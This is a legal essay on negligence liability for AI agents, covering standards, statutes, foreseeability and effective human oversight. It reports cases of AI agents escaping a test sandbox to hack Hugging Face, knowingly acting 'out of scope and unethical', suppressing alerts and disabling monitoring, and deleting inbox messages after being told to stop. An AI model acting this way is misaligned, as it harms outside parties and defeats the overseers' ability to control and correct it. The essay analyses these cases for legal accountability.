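AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had hacked outside companies and government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A company sued over such an incident might point out that its rivals have had similar ones.

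Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a company can be negligent for omitting a precaution even if its rivals omit it too. The court will ask why they all omit it, and the cheaper the precaution, the weaker the defence that nobody else takes it.

The company has a better defence if nobody knows how to prevent the failure. Hand wrote about *available* devices, and in 1928 a tug owner could buy a radio. If no laboratory can reliably stop an agent from obeying hostile instructions hidden in a web page, a court can't fault one laboratory for failing to do so. It can still ask whether the laboratory took cruder measures, such as keeping the agent off the open internet or taking away its passwords.

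In *Negligence & AI*, Och expects defendants to argue that no settled industry standards existed when the harm occurred and that claimants are judging them with hindsight. The objection about hindsight may be fair, since cases often end years after the events. But the lack of a settled standard does not lower the care the law requires. The tugs' owner also worked in an industry without a settled standard, and it lost. Where there is no custom, the court has to do the weighing itself.

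In such a small industry, one company's conduct can matter a great deal. Hand put weight on the four tows that sheltered at the Breakwater because their masters had faced the same choice a few hours earlier, without a lawsuit in mind. A claimant could similarly cite a rival laboratory that had isolated its test machines from the internet before anyone was hurt. Published safety research can also show that a precaution was known. But developers need not adopt unsettled research, so the two sides would probably argue about when a published technique became an available precaution.

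### What the voluntary standards ask for

The best-known American standard is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. It is voluntary and covers AI systems of every kind. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage, and human oversight comes up in several of them. Under the framework, an organisation should define who oversees each system, and should define, assess and document how they do it. It should also make sure that operators are proficient and have a way to override or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The framework gives no figure for how many actions a person should review or how fast she must be able to stop the system.

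ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation must go through a list of controls and justify any it leaves out. An outside auditor can certify that it meets the standard's requirements. The accompanying guidance suggests using human reviewers with authority to override the AI system's output.

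Neither document deals specifically with agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published one that does, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026, and it is also voluntary. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and access in advance, to require a person's approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and to check regularly that the human oversight still works. The payroll company required no approval for permanent deletions, so it would have fallen short of the framework. Foreign guidance doesn't bind an American court, but the furniture maker's expert witness could cite it to show that the precaution was well known.

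Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards "already carry legal force through existing tort law". They reason from *The T.J. Hooper* that American courts compare a defendant's conduct with reasonable practice instead of common practice, and that a voluntary framework such as NIST's can help define what is reasonable. "Legal force" is too strong a term. Choi thinks good standards could help a claimant prove carelessness, and that compliance would be persuasive but not conclusive evidence of care. Under the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper*, a court may also require more than an industry's written standards do, just as it may require more than the industry's custom. In *Lees v. Carthage College* (2013), a federal appeals court quoted the rule that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive as to negligence liability".

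A more practical problem is that the NIST framework is hard to violate. Choi points out that NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". If a company may choose its own threshold, a claimant will struggle to show that the company fell short of it.

Htin wants courts to make these documents the minimum standard of care anyway. When an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain, he would have the court presume the developer was negligent unless it produces records showing that it followed every step of a recognised process. That would help claimants, who usually can't see what happened inside the company. But he would accept any widely recognised standard, so that courts needn't decide which is best. Companies will tend to pick the one that is easiest to satisfy.

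### Safe harbours

A safe harbour gives defendants legal protection for complying with a standard, where compliance would otherwise only be evidence of reasonable care. Htin gives the example of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. He describes it as shielding developers who follow the NIST framework or a similar one.

The Texas protection is narrower. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intention of encouraging suicide or crime, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence to enforcement if it discovered its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognised framework. That defence doesn't apply to an ordinary negligence claim. If the furniture maker sued in Texas, the payroll company could still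 offer its compliance with a framework as evidence of care, as it could anywhere else.

A 2018 Ohio statute creates a safe harbour from liability for data breaches. A business that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework has a defence to tort claims, including negligence, alleging that its poor security led to the breach.

California considered something much broader for AI. An early version of SB 813 gave civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model or application if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Legislators then amended the bill repeatedly. The governor signed it on September 9, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's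 author, called it a framework for independent, third-party assessments of AI safety risks. The California Assembly's *SB 813*, an analysis of a 2026 version, describes auditors who check whether a system complies with state law or assess it against an "advanced safety standard". A developer would want the jury to see a good audit even if it brought no immunity.

The policy writer Dean Ball sets out the case for a general safe harbour in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Companies or a standards body would write down best practices, and a company that met them would be protected from liability. A company that thought it had a better method could sell its product without following them and rely on insurance. This would leave more room for invention than a licensing agency would. Ball mainly worries that the protection wouldn't last, because in his reading of history,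 limits on liability gradually erode.

Someone like the furniture maker would have the opposite worry. Under a safe harbour, the court would ask whether the payroll company followed the document instead of whether a $200 backup was worth buying. That might be acceptable if the document required backups for data that an agent can delete. If it only required the company to assess its risks, the customer would bear a loss that the company could easily have prevented.

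### When the paperwork is in order

Suppose the payroll company had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It had written a policy on human oversight, named and trained a responsible employee, listed accidental deletion in its risk register and reviewed all of this once a year. It could still have had one person handling forty approval requests while an agent deleted records that nobody had copied. The certificate would be good evidence that the company had a process, but it would not show that the company had made the backup whose absence is the basis of the furniture maker's claim.

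Kierans and colleagues give a much graver example. They cite research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that officials and companies practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance procedures. Kierans and colleagues still favour more documentation, and want NIST to rewrite its framework so that organisations have to record how they dealt with particular dangers and why they accepted particular trade-offs.

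Records of that kind would be useful in court to claimants as well as defendants. If the risk register listed deletions, the payroll company could hardly claim that it never expected one. Och warns that claimants may use a company's internal policies and public statements as evidence of the care it should have taken, and her article begins by advising companies to be cautious about how they discuss best practices. Firms might respond with vaguer policies, but she advises them to adopt realistic ones and to be able to show that staff carry them out.

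A court can answer much of the objection by asking for evidence that the oversight works. The payroll company could plant a few false duplicates among the agent's requests each week and record how many its employee catches. A record showing that she caught most of them last month is better evidence of the company's care than a policy requiring her to be vigilant.

### Breaking a statute and obeying one

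Under negligence per se, violating certain safety statutes is itself a breach of the standard of care, so the jury doesn't have to decide whether the conduct was reasonable. Traffic laws are the usual example. The doctrine applies only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened, the claimant is one of the people it protects, and the defendant has no accepted excuse. The claimant must still prove causation and damage. Some states apply a weaker rule, under which the violation is only evidence of negligence or creates a presumption that the defendant can rebut.

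*The T.J. Hooper* also involved a statute, which required a radio transmitter for calling for help. Hand said it had no bearing on the case, which was about a receiver for getting news. Similarly, if a privacy law required the payroll company to have a person approve any transfer of records to outsiders, breaking that law would not establish negligence in a case about deleted records.

The doctrine works best with precise rules. A court can easily tell whether a driver exceeded the speed limit. A statute that requires AI developers to "take reasonable care" gives the court no more guidance than negligence law already does.

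Violating a statute normally hurts a defendant more than complying with it helps. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be careless. Courts treat most safety statutes as a minimum because legislators write them for ordinary conditions, often years in advance and after a compromise. The main exception is pre-emption, where Congress decides that a federal rule should displace state law. A company that obeyed the federal rule might then escape a state negligence claim altogether.

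### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The most detailed statute on human oversight is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which Kierans and colleagues describe as covering mainly sensitive uses such as biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Article 14 governs how the provider, roughly the developer, designs the system, and Article 26 governs the deployer.

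Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The oversight measures must be commensurate with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

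The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies each item to the payroll employee.

| Article 14(4) | What the payroll employee would need |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | To know that the agent sometimes mistakes two genuine records for duplicates |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against other evidence | To know that after forty harmless requests she is likely to approve the next one unread |
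| (c) Interpret the output correctly | To see which records the agent matched, and on what grounds |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | To be able to restore a deleted record, which takes a backup |
| (e) Intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar | To be able to stop a deletion before it finishes |

The fifth paragraph adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

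Under Article 26, deployers must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers that control the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. All deployers must monitor the system and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the automatic logs that they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. Deployers may organise their own staff and resources as long as they carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified.

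Under the Act as passed, most of these duties were to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A claimant relying on either article must therefore first show that it applied on the day of the harm.

Htin complains that laws like this one require oversight without ensuring that anyone has the capacity for it. This is a little harsh on the two articles, which together cover the overseer's information, skill and authority, and the Act mentions automation bias by name. But they leave out time. Neither article limits how many decisions one person may have to review, unless a court reads such a limit into "necessary support", and an overloaded overseer can satisfy every other clause. Whether people can do what Article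 14 expects, even with enough time, is more a question for psychology than for law.

The Act would also be of limited use in a negligence case. It provides for regulators and fines, and the EU abandoned a companion directive on civil liability for AI in early 2025, so a European claimant depends on national law. In Germany, for example, a person who breaks a statute that protects others can owe them damages, but a court would first have to decide that Article 26 is such a statute. The payroll agent is also probably not high-risk, because it tidies records and doesn't evaluate workers. The furniture maker could cite Articles 14 and 26 only as an example of what careful people consider necessary.

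### California's approval bill

California's SB 833 would have been far more precise. According to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), the bill covered state agencies that run critical infrastructure, such as dams, power and water systems. An agency using AI there would have had to have a person monitor the system in real time and approve every plan or action before the system carried it out. At least one employee would have been responsible for this oversight and trained every year.

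A court could easily tell whether an agency had obeyed a rule like that. But a rule this strict needs an exception, and the exception became broader as the bill was revised. The first detailed version excused existing systems only if waiting for a human would destabilise them. The latest version would have let the people in charge of oversight replace prior approval with periodic review if they decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive". Many agencies would probably have decided that it was, since an agent that waits for approval at every step loses much of its speed.

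SB 833 has not become law. An Assembly committee held it on August 13, 2026, about six weeks after its deadline for agencies to comply. McNerney had meanwhile introduced a narrower bill, SB 1011, which would require human oversight when utilities use AI in electricity or gas infrastructure (DiFeliciantonio, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, 2026). SB 1011 went to the Senate's inactive file in May (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026).

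If either bill had passed, its main effect on negligence cases might have been indirect. SB 833 would have bound only state agencies, so a private company could not have violated it. But a claimant could have argued that if it was practical to approve each action an AI agent took at a dam, it was also practical to approve each change an agent made to a company's payroll file.

### The Senate proposals of autumn 2026

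In September 2026, senators were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers, one of several standards of care then circulating in Congress. Under this duty, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The phrase comes from negligence law, but an official would enforce this duty and could do so before anyone was hurt.

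Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, preferred liability, and on September 29 he announced a bill that would make AI firms liable for recklessly designing agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. It would also confirm that both can face criminal penalties for hacking. Roll Call described the bill as forthcoming on the morning of October 1, but later that day *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced it.

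Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because it generally requires that the defendant knew of a serious risk and went ahead regardless. The payroll company was arguably careless about deletions, but it would be difficult to call it reckless unless someone had warned it. If such a law were added to state negligence law, it would give victims a federal claim in the worst cases, but if it replaced state negligence law, it would free merely careless firms from liability.

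Hawley has also said that AI developers should face product-liability standards, as Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Under those standards, a claimant can often win without showing that anyone was reckless. At Hawley's hearing on September 30, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm went further and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He thought state tort law could hold them accountable in the meantime, because judges have long adapted it to new situations. He thought criminal law was less promising in some cases, since hacking offences can require proof of intent. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

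The White House took a different course. On the day Hawley announced his bill, AI executives signed a commitment to safety values, which President Trump called "morally binding". The document set out "layers of controls and audits" that companies should implement. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried about "empty declarations". The commitment does not give anyone a legal claim, but Och expects claimants to use public statements of this kind as evidence. A lawyer for someone harmed by an agent could show the document to the jury and ask which of those controls and audits the company had in place.

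## Foreseeability: which harms a defendant should have expected

In negligence, a defendant is liable only for harm of a general kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Even a company with few controls can therefore argue that nobody could have expected what its agent did. This defence is unusually well suited to cases involving AI agents, because developers often can't explain why an agent took a particular step, let alone predict it.

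### Duty, breach and proximate cause

Foreseeability can defeat a negligence claim at three stages. Abungu gives the example of an agent that controls home appliances. While the resident sleeps, the agent turns on the electric stove and something flammable nearby catches fire. She suffers burns and breathes in smoke. Suppose she sues the developer.

| Stage | Who decides | The question | In the stove case |
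|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Judge | Could the defendant have expected to put someone like the claimant at risk? | Are sleeping residents among the people a home agent might hurt? |
| Breach | Usually the jury | How likely and how serious did the danger look beforehand, and what could the defendant have done about it? | Was it careless to let the agent light a burner with nobody in the kitchen? |
| Proximate cause | Usually the jury | Is this injury the kind of harm that made the conduct careless? | Is a fire at night the kind of harm that made it careless? |

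American judges have disagreed about whether foreseeability belongs in the duty stage since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). A railway guard dislodged a package that turned out to contain fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some way off. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody would have expected the guard's act to endanger a person where she stood. Judge Andrews argued in dissent that people owe care to everyone, and that juries should deal with remote or freakish results under proximate cause. Courts in Arizona, Wisconsin, New Mexico and Kentucky have since removed foreseeability from the duty stage. Most states keep it there, so a judge who finds the harm unforeseeable can dismiss the claim before a jury hears it.

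At the breach stage, the P and L in the Hand formula are the probability and severity of harm that were foreseeable before the accident. No one needs to have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. Both were equally careless because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

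The details of the accident matter most under proximate cause. In *Tetro v. Town of Stratford* (1983), a Connecticut court asked whether the injury "was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A claimant can lose because the type of injury was unexpected, because it came about in an unexpected way, or because the defendant had no reason to think she was at risk. But courts have found harm foreseeable even after some very odd sequences of events. In an old railway case, a collision sent an engine round a circular track until it crashed again and hurt a passenger. In a New York case from 1938, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi.

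### The chain of events or the kind of harm

Abungu doesn't say why the agent turned on the stove, but suppose investigators find that the boiler had failed on a cold night, the agent had an instruction to keep the flat above 18°C, and the stove was the only other heat source it could control. A tea towel lay on the burner.

The developer's lawyer would describe the accident in those terms, arguing that no reasonable engineer could have expected a heating instruction, a broken boiler and a tea towel to combine into a fire. The resident's lawyer would say that an agent with control of a stove turned it on at the wrong time and burned someone, which any engineer could have expected. Both descriptions are accurate, but a judge who adopts the first at the duty stage will dismiss the claim, while one who adopts the second will let it go to a jury.

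The broader description seems better here because the developer could have required a person to press a button before a burner would light, which would have prevented the fire whatever the agent's reason for wanting heat. The developer did not need to foresee the tea towel to take that precaution. The exact sequence of events matters more when a different precaution would have been needed to interrupt it. If the agent had persuaded a neighbour to come in and light the stove by hand, the button would have been useless, and the resident would have to show that a careful developer would have considered that danger too.

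A description of the harm can also be too broad. Anyone can foresee that an agent might cause some harm, and if that were enough, the foreseeability requirement would never exclude anything.

Herbosch favours the broader approach. According to Abungu, he thinks a developer or user can be liable if a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen the category of harm, and that negligence law needs only targeted refinements. Weil takes a similar view of proximate cause. He accepts that some failures are hard to foresee, such as complex misalignment (an agent pursuing aims its makers never intended) or misuse by criminals, but he would still hold the developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk.

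Karnow is more pessimistic and doubts that either negligence or strict liability can deal with truly autonomous robots, according to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019). He argues that these robots interact with their surroundings in such complicated ways that neither their actions nor the resulting harms are foreseeable in the legal sense. He may well be right about the actions, but many of the harms seem foreseeable. For example, anyone can foresee that an agent controlling a stove might start a fire, even without being able to predict what it will do on a given night.

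### Abungu's argument from design choices

Abungu wants courts to use the broad description at the duty stage when an autonomous agent injures someone and the victim sues the developer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent's opacity and autonomy result from choices its developer made.
2. A developer whose own choices made a harm hard to predict shouldn't escape liability because the harm was hard to predict.
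3. Personal injury is serious enough to justify easing the victim's burden.
4. Judges should therefore find a duty by broad category, and leave the details of the accident to the jury under breach and proximate cause.

The first premise draws on work by Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar about abstraction, the engineer's habit of defining a problem by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. The designer of a coffee machine thinks about turning water and beans into coffee, not about where the beans come from. Abungu argues that AI developers similarly aim for accurate results and ignore whether anyone can follow the reasoning. They could use decision trees, rule-based systems or shallow neural networks, but they prefer transformers, the complex networks behind current language models, because these perform better. He argues that developers also choose to make their systems autonomous.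 In reinforcement learning, for example, a developer specifies a reward and lets the model find its own way to obtain it.

This is only partly convincing for opacity. Nobody has built a decision tree that can plan a week's meals, order the food and run the oven. A developer that wants a capable agent has to use a large neural network, so its choice is whether to build the agent at all. Abungu comes close to conceding this when he writes that the risks of abstraction are "inseparable from the benefits". He also considers the objection that AI companies invest heavily in making their models easier to interpret, and replies that they treat this as secondary to performance. That may be a fair criticism of their priorities, but it doesn't show that more research would have produced a transparent agent by now.

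The premise is much stronger for autonomy. Somebody decides whether the agent can control the stove and whether it must ask permission first. Feng and colleagues treat that decision as separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can limit what its agent is able to do even if it can't see why the agent acts as it does.

For the second premise, Abungu cites two California cases. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, who couldn't prove which of them had hit him. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. In each case the court made the defendants disprove causation because their conduct had left the claimant without evidence. The motel case is a good analogy for oversight because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A company that doesn't monitor its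 agent may likewise leave the victim with no record of what went wrong.

But the defendants in both cases had already been careless, so the cases support helping a claimant prove causation once she has shown a breach. They give less support to easing her burden on duty, before anyone has shown that the developer did anything wrong.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, has concluded that developers could be liable if they have created a "source of danger", according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*.

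The third premise is less controversial. Abungu cites the tort scholar Christian Witting, who points out that a company's financial loss is calculable while a person's body is irreplaceable. But this premise limits the proposal to personal injury, so the proposal would not help the furniture maker whose payroll records were deleted.

The effect would vary by state. Oregon's courts already presume a duty, so nothing would change there. Judges in Iowa and Nebraska also presume one but let policy reasons defeat the presumption. Abungu would allow this only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security. The change would be largest in states such as New York, where judges now examine the particular facts before they recognise a duty. Under the proposal, any personal injury to anyone from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the defendant's agent would count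 as foreseeable. The resident with the stove could then get past the duty stage in all four states.

This conclusion is easier to defend than the argument for it. Drivers owe care to other road users even if nobody could have predicted the particular crash, and that duty doesn't depend on how cars are designed. Judges could treat agent developers the same way, whether or not opacity is a choice.

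The proposal also achieves less than it may seem to, because a developer that loses on duty can still tell the jury that it had no reason to expect the accident. Abungu thinks the two later stages already treat claimants fairly, but he infers this from the legal tests and offers no evidence about how juries decide.

### The fear of unlimited liability

Courts limit liability partly because, in the words of a textbook Abungu quotes, "the consequences of an act go forward to eternity". In *Ryan v. New York Central R.R. Co.* (1866), a railway carelessly started a fire, and the court held it liable for the natural and ordinary results but not for more distant damage. AI agents increase this concern because the same agent may run in a million homes and can affect people far from whoever gave it a task.

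In an article on tort law, Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the test for duty. They argue that making people pay for harm they couldn't foresee is unlikely to make them more careful, because they don't know what to guard against. Abungu replies that the jury would still consider foreseeability later. He adds that a looser duty test might encourage general precautions, such as more transparent designs, and would help injured people get their cases heard.

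He responds to the worry about runaway liability by saying that the proposal covers only personal injury and that a developer can still win by showing it was careful. Neither limit would cap the total. If one flaw caused by a developer's carelessness burned a thousand people, the developer could owe damages to all of them. That might ruin the company, but it is hard to see why the last victim should have a weaker claim than the first.

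### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack, about 700 of its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days. In a report on August 26, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised Hugging Face's systems, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test.

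METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), METR found that some agents' written reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", and that the agents had not tried to notify humans. Their apparent awareness is useful mainly as evidence about monitoring, because anyone reading that reasoning as it appeared might have stopped them. It doesn't make the agents liable, since they have no legal personality.

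If Hugging Face sued for negligence, the two sides could describe the attack as differently as the lawyers described the stove fire. OpenAI might say that nobody could have expected hundreds of agents to work together for days against this particular company. Hugging Face might say that OpenAI told powerful models to hack and should have expected them to hack an outsider. The isolated test environment supports Hugging Face's broader description. OpenAI presumably built it because models like these could do damage outside it, which would weaken any claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

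Public warnings also preceded the attack. Abungu's article, published three months earlier, lists agents that override their guardrails among the known risks. It also cites a 2024 warning from a United Nations advisory board about "loss of human control over autonomous agents".

None of this proves that OpenAI was careless. Isolating a dangerous test is a precaution, and Hugging Face would need to show that the isolation or the monitoring fell short of reasonable care. Its claim would also be harder because nobody was physically injured. Abungu's proposal therefore wouldn't apply, and a court might treat much of the loss as purely economic.

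### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His complaint alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, which is interference with rights that the public shares, but not negligence (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*). Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant and court orders on how OpenAI tests its models. He could win without the court deciding what reasonable care required.

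His factual allegations are still close to what a negligence claimant would need. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models behave unpredictably and can often take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task. He also alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, yet deliberately left out safeguards during testing that it builds into its public models.

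Bonta also alleges serious gaps in monitoring, saying that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other parties' resources. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face had already detected and shut down the intrusion on its own.

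The missed signs, if Bonta can prove them, would probably be a negligence claimant's strongest evidence. OpenAI could dispute which harms a general warning about AI hacking covered, but it would have a much harder time arguing that an attack on an outsider was unexpected after its agents had already escaped and started using outsiders' resources.

According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. Rijo notes that Bonta's press release refers to at least 80 "cyber incidents", while the complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. A jury would judge OpenAI by what it knew or should have known in July, so incidents after the attack couldn't show that OpenAI should have expected it.

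OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This comparison might help OpenAI on breach, by supporting a defence that it followed common industry practice, but it could hurt on foreseeability. If the laboratories had all identified the problem before July, a reasonable developer would have expected it.

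### The LASST suit and the missing negligence claim

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had sued OpenAI over the same attack on September 29. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by "knowingly" accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing someone or something else to do so. LASST brought this claim through the Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. It seeks court orders and legal fees, but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

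A negligence claimant would need to show only that OpenAI should have expected the harm, which is easier than proving actual knowledge. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's accusation that the company knew its agents were running amok. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on July 5 and resumed its tests two days later, shortly before the attack. If that is true, OpenAI knew of a problem with the tests but may not have known that its agents would attack Hugging Face.

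LASST also relies on California Civil Code section 1714.46, which bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could still answer a negligence claim by arguing that it had no reason to expect the agents to act as they did.

LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action. Florida has come closer to a negligence case. Two of the ten counts in its June 2026 lawsuit over ChatGPT allege negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Florida filed that suit before the attack on Hugging Face, but in September it cited the agents' break-ins when it asked a court for immediate restrictions (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). By early December 2026, no ruling on the attack had been reported in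 any of the three cases.

### How one incident changes the next case

What a defendant should have foreseen depends on when it acted. Before the summer of 2026, a developer could have argued that an attack by hundreds of escaped agents was only a theoretical possibility. OpenAI disclosed such an attack on July 21. A developer that ran a test similar to OpenAI's that autumn would have trouble calling an attack like this unforeseeable, even under the narrow approach, because it could have read about a nearly identical chain of events.

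Lawyers see the same change in lawsuits over chatbots. A commentary in the National Law Review warns companies that they can no longer win by arguing "We couldn't have known", because claimants will point out that this kind of risk is already documented.

An incident is mainly a warning about similar harms. The attack on Hugging Face involved models that had instructions to hack and lacked some of their usual safeguards. The payroll company could fairly say that it learned little from the news about the risk of deleted records. A report that another firm's bookkeeping agent had deleted a client's files would be much more relevant, and a careful company would check its own backups after reading it.

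Publication also affects who should have known about a risk. Every developer can learn from the 27 incidents that OpenAI made public, but only OpenAI and anyone else who knew of the more than fifty others could learn from those. A company that investigates and publishes its failures therefore gives future claimants evidence, which may discourage it from investigating.

According to Boone, OpenAI reported in the autumn of 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that now relies on software alone to monitor a similar agent should expect that the agent might switch that software off.

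## What makes human oversight effective or merely nominal

An agent can't switch off a human supervisor, but she may still fail to stop it because she is tired, badly informed or acts too late. A court therefore needs to know more than whether someone was watching. Oversight is effective if the supervisor could realistically have changed the outcome, and nominal if she lacked the time, information, skill or authority to do so.

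### Conditions that a court can check

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, write that a person might legitimately be held responsible for a system's decision if she has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. These four conditions also work as a test of whether oversight is effective, with two additions: the overseer needs a motive to intervene, and she must still be able to stop or undo the action.

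| What the overseer needs | Evidence a court could ask for |
|---|---|
| Information | What was on her screen, and whether it came from an independent record or from the agent's own account |
| Time | How many requests she handled per shift, and how long she spent on each |
| Skill | Her training, and her results when someone planted errors |
| Authority | Whether she could refuse a request without a manager's consent |
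| Motive | How the company assesses her, and what happens to staff who slow the work down |
| A chance to act | How fast the agent acts, whether the stop control works, and whether a backup exists |

If one of these is missing, the rest can be useless. An expert with full authority can't help if a deletion takes two seconds and nobody kept a copy. Telling an agent to wait also doesn't guarantee that it will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

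Evidence that someone tried to supervise is easier to find than evidence that she could have succeeded. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an eye-tracking study of people checking a coding agent's work, distinguishes how carefully people believe they checked, what they visibly did to check, and whether they found and fixed a defect that the researchers planted. In a lawsuit, the payroll employee could testify that she was careful, and the company's logs might show that she opened the right file, but neither would show that she was likely to catch the error.

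### What the human is there to do

Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers often require a human in the loop without specifying that person's role, which makes it impossible to tell whether the requirement works. They list nine possible roles. The last column of the table shows how each applies to a person who approves an agent's requests all day.

| Role | Purpose | Does the approver fill it? |
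|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and cases the system doesn't fit | Only if she reads the requests and can judge them |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down in an emergency | Only if she notices the emergency and can stop the agent |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | Hardly, if all she can say is that the request looked normal |
| Dignitary | Respect people by not leaving decisions about them to a machine | Barely, if she never thinks about the person affected |
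| Accountability | Give the law someone to hold responsible | Yes, even if she couldn't have prevented the harm |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Yes, while each request waits for her |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Yes |
| Interface | Connect the system to its users | Perhaps, if customers can reach her |

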